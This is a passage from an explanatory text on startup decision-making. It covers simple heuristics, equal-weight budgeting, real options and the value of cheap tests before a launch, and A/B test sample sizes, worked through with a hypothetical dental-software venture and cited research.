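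Şimşek and Buckmann then ran five methods on 63 data sets from fields including business, medicine and sport. Tallying was generally the most accurate when there were only a few examples to learn from. When the methods could learn from half of the cases, the order reversed. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, was right 74.7 per cent of the time, take-the-best 74.3, a single cue 73.4 and tallying 72.5. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) later compared simple rules on 56 data sets with methods including random forests and support vector machines, two powerful machine-learning methods. The simple rules were on average a few percentage points behind the best method, though in many data sets they performed best at some sample sizes.

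Simple rules lost more clearly in the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast unit sales at Walmart. They had 42,840 series to forecast, using more than five years of daily sales. *M5 accuracy competition* (2021) reports that the data also included outside information, such as explanatory variables, and many products that sell only now and then. According to notes in *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), the best entry was 22.4 per cent more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, and the top 50 competitors all used LightGBM, a machine-learning method. The winner was an undergraduate with no experience in forecasting.

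Only 7.5 per cent of the teams beat a simple benchmark, exponential smoothing, which forecasts each product from its own past sales and gives recent ones more weight. A founder who sets up a complicated model in a week is more likely to fall short of this benchmark than to beat it. Still, the best models beat it by a lot, partly by learning from thousands of products at once. The dental founders do a simpler version of this when they pool their four channels. A venture with no sales history could in principle learn from other firms' data in the same way, if it can get the data and if those firms' customers behave like its own.

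### Equal shares of an investment

Founders with several channels or products also have to divide money among them, as investors do among assets, though investors have far more data. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared giving each asset an equal share with 14 models that calculate the best mix from past returns. They used seven sets of monthly returns and scored each method only on months after those used to set the mix. No model was consistently better than equal shares in return per unit of risk, value to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required.

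The economists then calculated that, with figures typical of American shares, the standard model needs more than 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors usually have 60 or 120. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how much a small estimation error can distort the mix. Two assets both return 8 per cent a year and move almost exactly together, so the right mix is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the model's mix puts 635 per cent of the money into that asset and bets 535 per cent against the other. In simulations, the models beat an equal split when the record was long, when the best mix was much better than an equal one, and when there were few assets.

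A founder meets the last of these conditions but usually not the other two. The 2006 draft also found that forbidding bets against an asset reduced the damage, and founders face a similar limit because they can't spend less than nothing on trade fairs. So the dental founders' errors would be much milder than those of the investor in the example.

The result has held up fairly well with newer data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the tests with six data sets running to 2023. More strategies beat equal shares on some data sets than in the original study, but none did so on every data set and measure. The standard model's return per unit of risk was more than twice that of equal shares on one data set (0.42 against 0.19) and less than a third of it on another (0.06 against 0.22), and an investor could not have known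 in advance which result to expect. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* presents a strategy that beats equal shares, but it does so by mixing them with estimated ones, much as the dental founders would by moving a third of the way towards each channel's own average.

### Spotting customers who have left

An online shop rarely hears from customers who have stopped buying, so it can waste money sending them offers or overstate its growth by still counting them as customers. In 2008 Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared two ways of deciding who has left. The first, which managers already used, was the *hiatus heuristic*, which treats anyone who has bought nothing for a set time as gone. The cutoff was nine months at a clothing retailer and an airline, and six months at an online CD shop. The second was the Pareto/NBD model, which uses the timing and number of each customer's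 past purchases to estimate how often that person buys and how likely they are to have left for good.

The rule classified 83 per cent of the clothing retailer's customers correctly, against 75 per cent for the model. For the airline, the rule got 77 per cent right and the model 74, and for the CD shop both got 77. The rule also did at least as well at picking out the best future customers. But the model was better at predicting how much the whole customer base would buy, which a founder needs for a sales forecast.

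Three firms are a small sample, and a later study got different results. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* found that the model beat the rules at identifying active customers, picking the best ones and predicting how many purchases each would make. It did badly only at predicting the date of the next purchase, where the errors were too large for practical use. The results may differ partly because some firms' customers vary more than others'. A rule that counts customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase is slow to flag a weekly buyer who has left, and it wrongly flags someone who buys one coat every winter.

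The hiatus rule's success also may not depend on scarce data. *Prediction with Smart Data*, a talk on 60 data sets from business, weather, sport and medicine, reports that the rule beat complex methods in many of them, and that adding other variables to the complex methods did not improve them. It attributes this mostly to the time since the last event, which matters far more than anything else. If so, a founder with plenty of data can still use the rule, as long as that cue dominates.

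Quickly changing conditions also favour rules that use only recent data. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits caused by flu. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that a rule using only the most recent observed value forecast more accurately. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, the comparison covered March 2007 to August 2015, and Google's engineers revised their algorithm several times in that period before the company shut the service down. The search data could not distinguish people who were ill from people who had read about flu in the news. But the simple rule works only if someone counts real flu cases, just as a founder can use last month's sales as a forecast only once the venture has made some.

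### Rules that firms learn for themselves

Psychologists usually test rules on a fixed question with a known answer, but founders also have to choose the question, and they write many of their rules themselves. In 2011 Christopher Bingham and Kathleen Eisenhardt reported on six technology ventures from Finland, Singapore and the United States that were entering foreign markets. Through interviews at the firms, they traced what each venture had learned from one country to the next and found that much of it took the form of simple rules.

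The ventures first learned rules about which opportunities to take and how to carry them out, and later learned rules about timing and which opportunities to put first. For the dental venture, the early rules might be "Only call clinics with at least three dentists" and "Install the software in person", and the later ones "Open one new city a quarter" and "Serve existing cities before new ones". Bingham and Eisenhardt also found that the firms dropped some rules and replaced others, leaving fewer, more general ones.

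The study describes how ventures learn but can't establish that the rules made them grow. The sample is small, and the rules came from a handful of countries, so some may reflect one lucky launch. A founder who enters Germany with a local partner and succeeds, then enters France without one and fails, has two observations and many possible explanations. Strong patterns show up quickly in a small sample, as Şimşek and Buckmann calculated, but weak ones take more observations to detect, and the founder can't easily tell which kind she has found.

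In 2009 Jason Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham used a computer simulation to study how many rules a venture should have. The simulated firm faced a stream of opportunities. Its rules fixed some features of the ones it would pursue, and it improvised the rest. With more rules, the firm acted efficiently and made fewer mistakes but missed opportunities that didn't fit. With fewer, it could pursue almost anything, but improvising took attention and produced errors.

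Firms performed best with a moderate amount of structure. Slightly too many rules hurt performance a little, while too few hurt it much more. As the market became less predictable, the best amount of structure fell and the range that worked narrowed. In a predictable market, many ways of organising worked about equally well. Davis and colleagues concluded that young firms, which start with almost no structure, should add some quickly in every kind of market.

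The last conclusion counts against the advice that founders should stay flexible for as long as the market is uncertain. It comes from a model whose programmers chose the penalty for improvising, so it can't establish how many rules a real venture needs. But it fits the sales-channel example, in which a founder with no rules moves the budget each month in response to new readings that mostly reflect luck.

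### Speed and simplicity

In 1989 Eisenhardt published a study of eight firms in the microcomputer industry, where technology and competitors were changing quickly. The teams that made decisions fast used more information than the slow ones and considered more alternatives. They settled major strategic questions in about two to four months, while the slow teams took a year or more.

Fast teams watched current figures on their own operations and markets, such as orders, stock and cash, so they already knew the state of the business when a decision came up. Slow teams relied more on planning and forecasts. Fast teams also compared several options at the same time, which quickly shows each one's strengths and weaknesses, while slow teams tended to examine one option, reject it and start on another. When a fast team could not agree, the chief executive decided after hearing the others. Slow teams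 waited for consensus or for an outside event to force a decision.

For the dental founders, this would mean tracking sign-ups, cancellations and cash on a weekly page and comparing three pricing schemes side by side at the meeting. They could decide the same afternoon and still have done more analysis than a rival that spends four months on a single proposal. A venture can combine the habits that saved the fast teams time with simple rules, which require less information. For instance, it could check current figures every week and change a price only when they pass a limit the founders set beforehand.

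Eisenhardt's fast firms also performed better, but eight firms in one industry are too few to show why. Good performance may have sped up their decisions, since a firm that is doing well has less to argue about. In 1991 William Judge and Alex Miller studied 32 organisations in biotechnology, textiles and hospitals. Those that considered more options at the same time decided faster in all three fields, but faster decisions were associated with better performance only in biotechnology, the fastest-changing of the three.

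### Does speed cause growth?

In the largest of these studies, published in 2003, Robert Baum and Stefan Wally surveyed 318 chief executives to measure how quickly their firms made strategic decisions, then followed the firms from 1996 to 2000. Faster decisions predicted higher growth and profit. Because Baum and Wally measured speed first, growth between 1996 and 2000 can't explain why some firms were fast. But some firms may already have been growing in 1996, and that growth could have made them both decisive then and larger later.

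Founders' experience could also explain why fast decisions and growth go together. In 2005 Daniel Forbes studied Internet start-ups and found that those with older managers, or managers who had started firms before, made decisions faster. Experience may well help a venture grow regardless of speed, because experienced founders know more customers and investors.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Half of a group of founders are experienced, and their ventures grow by 30 per cent a year, while the others' ventures grow by 10 per cent. Speed has no effect on growth, but 70 per cent of the experienced founders decide fast, against 30 per cent of the inexperienced. The fast ventures will then grow by 24 per cent on average and the slow ones by 16 per cent, and a researcher who doesn't account for experience will attribute the 8-point difference to speed. Baum and Wally's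 result is better evidence than a comparison at a single moment, but nobody in these studies assigned speed at random. Speed probably helps in fast-changing markets, but the size of the benefit is much less certain.

Fast decisions can also create pressure to decide even faster. In 2002 Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning described this pattern, which they called a speed trap, at an Internet start-up they had observed closely. The firm's quick early decisions led the people around it to expect still quicker ones, so each round left less time to think. The pressure came from the firm's own past choices as much as from the market.

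The longer founders will have to live with a decision, the more time it deserves. Suppose the dental founders must choose between charging per clinic and charging per dentist, and the better scheme earns 2,000 euros a month more. If they choose today, they will pick the better one 60 per cent of the time. If they study the question for three months, they will pick it 75 per cent of the time, but they earn nothing extra during those months.

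Over one year, choosing today earns an expected 14,400 euros extra, and choosing after three months of study earns 13,500. Over two years, choosing today earns 28,800 and studying first earns 31,500. The two options are equal at 15 months. If sales would reveal a wrong choice within three months, and the founders could then switch cheaply, they should choose today however long the scheme will last. If they have to promise clinics the same terms for three years, studying first earns an expected 6,300 euros or so more than choosing today.

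## What a cheap test is worth before a large commitment

The dental founders can change a wrong price later, but they can't recover the 300,000 euros if the launch fails. Before a commitment of that size, a cheap test can be worth several times what it costs, but only if a bad result would make the founders stop. Its value also depends on the chance of success, how often the test gives a wrong result and how long it takes.

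### How the chance to stop gives a test its value

Suppose the founders put their chance of success at 10 per cent. A launch would then return an average of 200,000 euros, a tenth of the 2,000,000-euro prize, which is 100,000 euros less than it costs. Without a test, they should not launch.

For 30,000 euros, they could instead let some clinics try a rough version and ask for a deposit from those that want to keep it. This test passes 80 per cent of ideas that would succeed after a full launch and 20 per cent of those that would fail.

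Of 1,000 ventures in this position, 100 would have good ideas, and 80 of those would pass the test. The other 900 have bad ideas, and 180 of those pass. So 260 ventures pass, and 80 of them, or 31 per cent, would succeed. Of the 740 that fail the test, only 20, or less than 3 per cent, would have succeeded. The launch breaks even at a 15 per cent chance of success, so the founders should launch if they pass the test and stop if they fail.

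All 1,000 ventures pay for the test, which costs 30 million euros in total. The 260 that pass spend 78 million on launches, and the 80 successes bring in 160 million. That leaves 52 million, or 52,000 euros per venture. Testing does better than launching every time because it avoids 740 launches, which saves 222 million, far more than the 30 million spent on tests and the 40 million lost by dropping 20 good ideas.

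Founders have only one venture, so the range of possible outcomes matters to them as well as the average. If they test first, they have a 74 per cent chance of losing 30,000 euros, an 18 per cent chance of losing 330,000 and an 8 per cent chance of gaining 1,670,000. If they launch at once, they have a 90 per cent chance of losing 300,000. The test therefore also makes them much less likely to end up almost broke.

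If the chance of success is 60 per cent, launching at once is worth 900,000 euros, while testing first and following the result is worth only 762,000 because the founders would drop too many good ideas. Even if an idea failed the test, its chance of success would still be 27 per cent, well above the break-even point, so the founders should launch whatever the test shows and shouldn't pay for it.

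### Committing, testing or walking away

Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the prize, *X* the cost of the launch and *Y* the cost of the test. The test passes a share *a* of good ideas and a share *b* of bad ones. The three choices are worth:

- Walk away: 0
- Commit now: *pV* − *X*
- Test first: *paV* − [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]*X* − *Y*

In the formula for testing first, *pa* is the chance that the idea is good and passes, so *paV* is the expected prize. The square brackets hold the chance of a pass, whether deserved or not, which is also the chance of paying for the launch. Subtracting the value of committing from the value of testing shows that testing is better when

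(chance of a fail) × *X* > *p*(1 − *a*)*V* + *Y*

A test is worth running when the launch money it saves exceeds the value of the good ideas it wrongly rejects plus the cost of the test.

With the dental venture's figures, committing is worth 2,000,000*p* − 300,000 and testing is worth 1,420,000*p* − 90,000. Testing beats walking away when *p* is above 6.3 per cent and beats committing when *p* is below 36.2 per cent.

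| Chance of success | Commit now, euros | Test first, euros | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | −240,000 | −47,000 | Walk away |
| 10% | −100,000 | 52,000 | Test |
| 15% | 0 | 123,000 | Test |
| 30% | 300,000 | 336,000 | Test |
| 60% | 900,000 | 762,000 | Commit |

The test adds most at 15 per cent, where launching and walking away are equally good choices for the founders. Below about 4 per cent or above about 41 per cent, even a free test is worthless, because neither result would change what they should do.

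A cheap test helps founders who forecast badly. They don't need to know whether their chance of success is 10 or 30 per cent, since testing is the best choice at both. They still have to guess the payoff and the accuracy of the test, and a wildly optimistic guess at the payoff will make almost any test look worthwhile.

In the main example in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015), a startup needs $11 million and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $1 billion, so funding it outright loses $1 million on average. An experiment can show whether the chance is really 10 per cent or zero, and one time in ten the result is good. After a good result the investment is worth $89 million net of its cost, so an investor can sensibly spend up to $8.9 million on the experiment, about 80 per cent of what the project itself costs. The paper's appendix derives a more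 general comparison that also lets the investor go ahead after a bad result.

### When the test stops paying

The next table keeps the dental venture's chance of success at 10 per cent and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Starting figure | Testing is worth nothing at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the test | 30,000 euros | 82,000 euros |
| Good ideas that pass | 80% | 49% |
| Bad ideas that pass | 20% | 39% |
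| Share of the prize lost through delay | 0% | 33% |

Founders can easily run a test that passes 39 per cent of bad ideas. Dentists who like the founders may praise the software but never buy it, which is a good reason to ask for a deposit. Small samples and other sources of misleading feedback can do as much harm. Missing more good ideas is acceptable, because they are rare here and each bad idea that passes costs 300,000 euros.

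A few months' delay probably won't reduce the prize by a third when the product is scheduling software, though it could if a rival copied the idea in the meantime. Delay matters more when the founders are fairly confident. At a 30 per cent chance of success, testing is worth only 36,000 euros more than committing without a test, and losing 7.5 per cent of the prize would cancel that advantage.

The value of the test also depends on the size of the commitment. If the launch cost less than about 95,000 euros, the founders should skip the test and launch even with a 10 per cent chance of success. A small launch is itself a test, and a more accurate one than a trial with a few clinics.

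Long shots gain the most from testing. Suppose three ideas offer a 20 per cent chance of 1,000,000 euros, a 10 per cent chance of 2,000,000 and a 5 per cent chance of 4,000,000, and each loses 100,000 euros on average if the founders launch at once. If the founders run the same test first, the ideas are worth 34,000, 52,000 and 61,000 euros respectively. The test limits the loss on a bad idea without reducing the large prize. *Falling Forward* (1999) applies the same reasoning to business failure, recommending that founders pursue opportunities with widely varying outcomes but invest only if conditions turn out to be favourable.

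### A venture as a series of experiments

A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later investment. The idea comes from financial options, which let the holder buy a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that founding and financing a venture both consist of buying real options. Nobody can work out in advance which new product will succeed, so founders and investors have to put in some money to find out, then decide whether to put in more.

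Among American startups that received a first round of venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55 per cent ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the money invested, but those few produced about half of the total gross return. At one large and successful venture capital firm, the scores that partners gave to ventures when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. The partners had already rejected most of the ventures they saw, so they may be better at spotting hopeless cases than this suggests, but they could barely tell which of the ventures they funded would do well.

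Venture capitalists therefore invest in stages. Each round pays for work meant to settle a particular doubt, such as whether the technology works or whether customers will buy it. If the results are bad, the investors can refuse to fund the next round. They often bring in a new investor at each stage, because an outsider has less reason to defend the earlier decision.

Kerr and colleagues also compared ventures that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with other new firms matched by industry, starting year and initial number of employees. By 2007, 75 per cent of the venture-backed firms had closed, against 66 per cent of the others. Yet total employment in the venture-backed group had grown to 3.6 times its starting level, while in the comparison group it had fallen to two-thirds. Staged finance should produce this pattern, but investors also pick ventures that they expect to grow,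 and the comparison can't separate the effect of their choices from the effect of the stages.

Passing a test is of little use to founders who can't raise the money to act on it. Suppose the dental founders had only enough money for the test and had to raise the 300,000 euros afterwards. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the test would be worth nothing if their chance of raising the money after a pass were below 37 per cent. Investors call the risk of not raising the money *financing risk*. Founders can reduce it by raising more at the start, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that this leaves investors less able to pull out, which can make them unwilling to fund the venture at all.

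Some ventures can sell a good test result instead. A biotechnology startup's tests may raise a drug's estimated chance of becoming a major product from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The founders can then sell the project, because a pharmaceutical company can check the science and patents protect the startup from theft. Clean-energy startups have fewer buyers of this kind, and they often have to build a large plant before anyone knows whether the technology pays.

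### What changed when experiments became cheaper

In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and computing power. Renting costs more per unit than owning, but it let online ventures find out whether anyone wanted their product before they made a large commitment to their own servers. Dropbox, which started in 2007, kept its files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved them to its own.

*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) uses this change to study how cheaper experiments affected 8,961 ventures that raised a first round between 2002 and 2010. It compares industries that could benefit from rented computing, such as software and online retail, with industries that couldn't, such as drugs and semiconductors. It takes the difference between the two groups' changes after 2005, which removes the effect of anything that influenced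 both groups equally.

First funding rounds in the industries affected by cloud computing became 15 to 27 per cent smaller relative to the others. Among ventures that survived three years or more, total money raised did not differ between the two groups, so cloud computing had made it cheaper to try a business but not to run one at full size. The number of newly funded ventures rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the affected industries, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere.

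In the affected industries, the founders who got money were also younger than before and less likely to have already started a firm. Their ventures failed more often, but those that raised a second round had risen in value by 15 to 20 per cent more than comparable ventures elsewhere.

Ewens and colleagues explain this with a formula. The lowest chance of early success an investor should accept is the cost of the first round divided by what the venture would be worth after succeeding. If success would make a venture worth $30 million, a $4 million first round requires a 13.3 per cent chance, and a $2 million round requires 6.7 per cent. The cheaper round therefore makes ventures with chances between these two figures worth funding. They usually fail, but an early success is a bigger surprise and raises their value more. If investors had simply begun funding worse businesses, the successful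 ones should not have risen in value faster.

Other things happened in those years, including the financial crisis and the arrival of phone apps, but the results held when the researchers left out 2009 or the ventures connected with apps. The results faded when the researchers moved the assumed date of the change a year earlier or later. The study is good evidence that cheaper experiments altered which ventures got funded. It doesn't show that a given venture grows faster because it tests, and a higher valuation doesn't necessarily mean higher sales.

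Investors also gave the new ventures less attention. They were 14 to 21 per cent less likely to take a board seat, although inexperienced founders probably need more guidance than others. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had expected money to move away from fields where experiments are expensive, such as clean energy. Ewens and colleagues found that the number of ventures funded in these fields did not fall, but the share going to them shrank as funding elsewhere nearly doubled.

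### When founders don't stop

All these calculations assume that founders stop after a bad result. If the dental founders have a 10 per cent chance of success but launch anyway after 29 per cent of failed tests, the test is worth nothing to them.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that people in new ventures have many reasons to carry on. The holder of a financial option can see its market price, can't do anything to raise that price, and loses the option on a fixed date. Founders have no such price or date, and they can always change the product. If ten clinics turn down the software, this doesn't prove that better software would fail or that vets wouldn't buy it. Adner and Levinthal compare this with testing a scientific hypothesis, where a success can show that an idea works somewhere, but no number of failures can rule out that it would work elsewhere.

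The people running a project also lose more when it closes than the people paying for it do. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had agreed to end but repeatedly spared.

Stopping also becomes less attractive as founders spend more. Once the dental founders have spent 200,000 of the 300,000 euros on the launch, finishing it costs only another 100,000, so they should continue at any chance of success above 5 per cent, down from 15. This is sensible, since they can't recover the money already spent. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls the pattern rational escalation. This escalation is a reason to run the test before the launch begins.

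One remedy is to set the stopping rule in advance, such as "Stop unless three of ten clinics have paid by the end of June". Adner and Levinthal think such rules make real-options reasoning valid but prevent founders from using what they learn from failure. Blue River's founders would never have gone on to sell to farmers if they had promised to stop when golf courses turned them down.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that besides stopping a project, a firm can delay, shrink or redirect it, and should revise its stopping rule as it learns. They blame poor management for projects that drag on, and suggest remedies such as announcing a spending limit and having one group start a project and another evaluate it. In their example, a team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places, expecting millions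 of people to own suitable devices within three years. With McGrath's advice, it switched to small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The firm later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that their critics treat a genuine trade-off as a problem of implementation. They have a point, because a stopping rule doesn't constrain a founder who can rewrite it after each result. But a spending limit solves part of the problem by capping the loss while leaving the founders free to change the product or the customers.

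There is little evidence on whether testing before a large commitment raises sales. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that firms that committed resources in stages had higher sales of new products. Neither starting with a small commitment nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect on its own. Twenty years after the exchange between McGrath and Adner, Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still describe the strategic value and proper use of real options as open problems.

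### What to do after a failed test

With 400,000 euros, the dental founders can pay for three tests and still afford the launch. Suppose they test up to three separate ideas, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, and launch the first that passes. This plan is worth about 119,000 euros, more than twice as much as a single test, and gives them an 18 per cent chance of a successful product. But each idea has to be new. A slightly changed version of an idea that has just failed probably still has close to a 3 per cent chance of success, and below about 6 per cent another test isn't worth its cost.

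*Active Product Development* (Oliveros, 2025) models a developer who improves a product gradually, with random setbacks, and can return to the best earlier version for a fee. The right response to a setback depends on how good that version is. Early on, when there is little worth returning to, the developer should give up after a large setback. Later, the developer should go back to the best version and try again, and near the end should launch that version instead of continuing to work on it. The model assumes that the developer knows how much profit each version would earn, which founders in a new market don't. Still, it gives founders a reason to quit more readily after a bad first test than after a bad fifth test that follows good results.

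What founders can reuse after a failure also affects how carefully they should build the thing they are testing. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, compare a rough build, which the founders must repair if the idea succeeds, with a solid one. The paper is pure theory and contains no data. It assumes that the test settles the question completely, and if money now and later counts the same, the rough build is better when

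extra cost of the solid build > *p* × repair cost + (1 − *p*) × extra value salvaged from the solid build after a failure

Suppose a solid version of the dental software would cost 50,000 euros more than a rough one, repairing the rough one would cost 60,000, and the chance of success is 10 per cent. The rough version is better unless the solid one would leave the founders with at least 49,000 euros more in reusable software if the test fails. If they plan to close the company after a failed test, almost nothing is reusable and they should build the rough version. If they plan to sell a modified version to vets, the solid one may be worth the extra cost.

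Two kinds of shortcut are bad however likely the idea is to succeed. Leaving patients' records unprotected can harm the clinics and the founders during the test, whether or not the idea works. Poor measurement, such as not recording which clinics use the software, makes the result less reliable, and the founders are paying for the test only to get that result.

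## What happens when startups test often

Startups that keep testing after their first big decision tend to grow faster than those that don't. Most of the evidence comes from startups that chose to test, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the growth. The youngest startups seem to gain least. They often have too few customers to measure a small improvement, and they can draw the wrong lesson from their results.

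### How many visitors a test needs

The dental founders' website now gets 500 visitors a day, and 3 per cent of them sign up for a free trial. The founders think a new headline could raise this to 3.6 per cent. They run an *A/B test*, which shows each visitor one of two versions at random and compares the results. The number of visitors they need for each version is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

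where *p*₁ is the current sign-up rate and *p*₂ is the rate they hope for. The square brackets hold the amount by which yes-or-no results vary by chance. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the founders an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of the size they hope for.

For the headline, this comes to 7.85 × 0.0638 / 0.000036, or about 13,900 visitors per version. The founders need twice that number for the whole test, which takes 56 days. A bigger improvement takes far fewer visitors to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates.

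| Sign-ups rise from 3% to | Visitors per version | Time at 500 visitors a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 750 | 3 days |
| 4.5% | 2,500 | 10 days |
| 3.6% | 13,900 | 56 days |
| 3.3% | 53,200 | 7 months |
| 3.03% | 5.1 million | 56 years |

The last row is a problem for a popular argument for constant testing. In *Can 1% Improvements Transform Your Business?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the strategy professor Sharique Hasan points out that a 1 per cent improvement every day for a year compounds to an enormous gain (about 38 times the starting figure). But the dental founders would need 56 years to confirm one improvement of that size, while a platform with ten million visitors a month could do it in about a month. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), platforms with more than ten million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical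 one lasts between three days and three months.

Many ventures have far fewer than 500 visitors a day. Bjarnason, Linåker and Fagerholm (2026) interviewed ten independent game developers for *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups* and note that such firms have very limited access to users before a game comes out. Hasan advises founders without enough data to think like experimenters anyway, by saying what they are comparing a change with and why they expect it to work. This resembles the scientific approach, which other researchers have tested in randomised trials.

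### What happens when founders stop a test early

If the dental founders can't wait 56 days, they may stop after a week, when each version has had 1,750 visitors. Even if the new headline really raises sign-ups to 3.6 per cent, they then have only a 17 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. To reach significance, the measured gap would have to be at least 1.2 percentage points, twice the true one. The significant results would show an average gap of 1.5 points, so the founders would expect sign-ups to rise by half when the true gain is a fifth.

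Short tests also produce a higher share of false winners. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes the founders try are as good as the headline and the other 90 do nothing. With one-week tests, the founders would identify about 1.7 of the good changes and mistake about 2.3 of the useless ones for improvements, so more than half of the winners would be false. With 56-day tests, they would identify 8 of the good changes, and the share of false winners would fall to 22 per cent. The chance of a false alarm also rises, from 5 to about 19 per cent, if the founders check the results ten times during a test and stop at the first significant difference.

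Changes that seem promising often fail. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), an evaluation of an AI model, uses 318 past A/B tests of websites. The new version won 137 of them, the original won 113, and 68 were inconclusive.

Founders don't always need a significant result, though. If two headlines cost the same, they can use whichever is ahead after a week, and they will pick the better one 84 per cent of the time. The size of the lead is still unreliable, as it was with the sales channels.

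How long a test should run also depends on what kinds of ideas the founders have. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) cites a 2020 result that when a few ideas are far better than the rest, a firm should run many small tests instead of a few large ones. Suppose one idea in twenty would double the dental founders' sign-ups and the others would do nothing. In 56 days they could test one idea thoroughly, with a 5 per cent chance of finding one that doubles sign-ups, or test 18 ideas for three days each, with a 52 per cent chance. With the shorter tests they might also adopt a useless change or two, but this would do little harm if the changes were free.

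Results from Amazon seem to point the other way. Teams there choose their own tests, and Kessler (2026) argues in *Rewarding Noise* that judging a test by its raw result rewards luck, because small tests are more likely than big ones to show large gains by chance. In 2024, one part of Amazon began using an estimate that pulls uncertain results towards the typical one, much as the dental founders moved each sales channel's estimate towards the shared average. Teams then ran fewer but more precise tests, and the true effects of the changes they tested varied more widely. In both cases, the gains come from bolder ideas. A venture with little traffic has even more reason to test them, because it can't detect small improvements.

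A large sample doesn't help if the two versions reach different people. Braun and Schwartz (2021) show in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that online advertising platforms choose a different mix of users for each advert, even during a test. If the dental founders test one advert about saving money and another about saving time, the platform may show the first mostly to clinic owners and the second mostly to receptionists. The founders then can't tell how much of the difference in clicks comes from the message and how much from the audience.

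### When bad luck ends a good option

Founders can also make mistakes when they act on the results. Suppose the dental founders earn a steady 10 euros for every 100 they spend on search adverts. Trade fairs would bring in 12 on average, with a monthly standard deviation of 12. The founders try the fairs and continue as long as the average return so far is at least 10. If it falls below 10, they go back to adverts permanently.

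Startups that check their results monthly have a 43 per cent chance of giving up on fairs after the first month and a 72 per cent chance of giving up within a year, although fairs are the better channel. If they went to fairs all year and judged the results once at the end, the chance of this mistake would be 28 per cent. Monthly checks do more harm here because each one is another chance to give up over bad luck.

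Founders are more likely to go on underrating a good channel than overrating a poor one. They keep using a channel they overrate and soon learn that it is poor, but they stop using one they underrate, so they get no more information that could change their minds. In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

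In Denrell and March's simulations, learners who repeated whatever had worked became biased against risky options, whose results vary widely, and new options, which people often handle badly at first. The bias was weaker when the learners adapted more slowly or less precisely. But if trade fairs really returned only 8 euros, founders who learned more slowly, waiting a year to judge them, would lose money for longer. One compromise is to set a minimum trial period and keep a small part of the budget for retrying options that failed once.

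### When the market changes before the lesson pays

Experimenting more isn't always the best response to a fast-changing market, though founders often hear that it is. In 2012 Hart Posen and Daniel Levinthal showed this with a computer model in which organisations chose repeatedly among options whose payoffs were unknown and could change. A change made an organisation's existing knowledge less valuable, which is a reason to explore. But if changes kept coming, anything it learned would soon be out of date too, so in some conditions it did better by relying more on what it already knew.

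In the dental founders' headline test, the better headline brings in about three extra sign-ups a day until something changes, such as a rival's price or what dentists worry about. If such changes come at random, about every 180 days on average, there is a 73 per cent chance that the result still holds when the 56-day test ends, and the founders can expect about 400 extra sign-ups from it. If changes come every 60 days on average, the chance falls to 39 per cent and the expected gain to about 70 sign-ups. Even in the faster market, a three-day test has a 95 per cent chance of ending before the next change, so founders in fast-changing markets have another reason to look for large effects, which short tests can detect.

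### Startups that adopted A/B testing

The largest study of frequent testing, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), compares startups' web traffic before and after they installed A/B testing software. It reports that performance was 30 to 100 per cent higher after a year of use. The study measured performance in page views, according to Duke University's summary, *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021).

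An earlier draft, *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019), covers 35,918 technology startups over 173 weeks from April 2015 to July 2018. The researchers used one database to see when each startup installed or removed a testing tool and another to estimate its weekly page views. About 17 per cent used a tool at some point, but only 6 per cent were using one at the end of the period, mainly because the most popular tool had dropped its free plan.

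Startups with a testing tool had about 16 times as many page views as those without, mostly because bigger startups are more likely to test. The researchers therefore compared each startup with itself before and after it adopted a tool, then adjusted for other changes one at a time.

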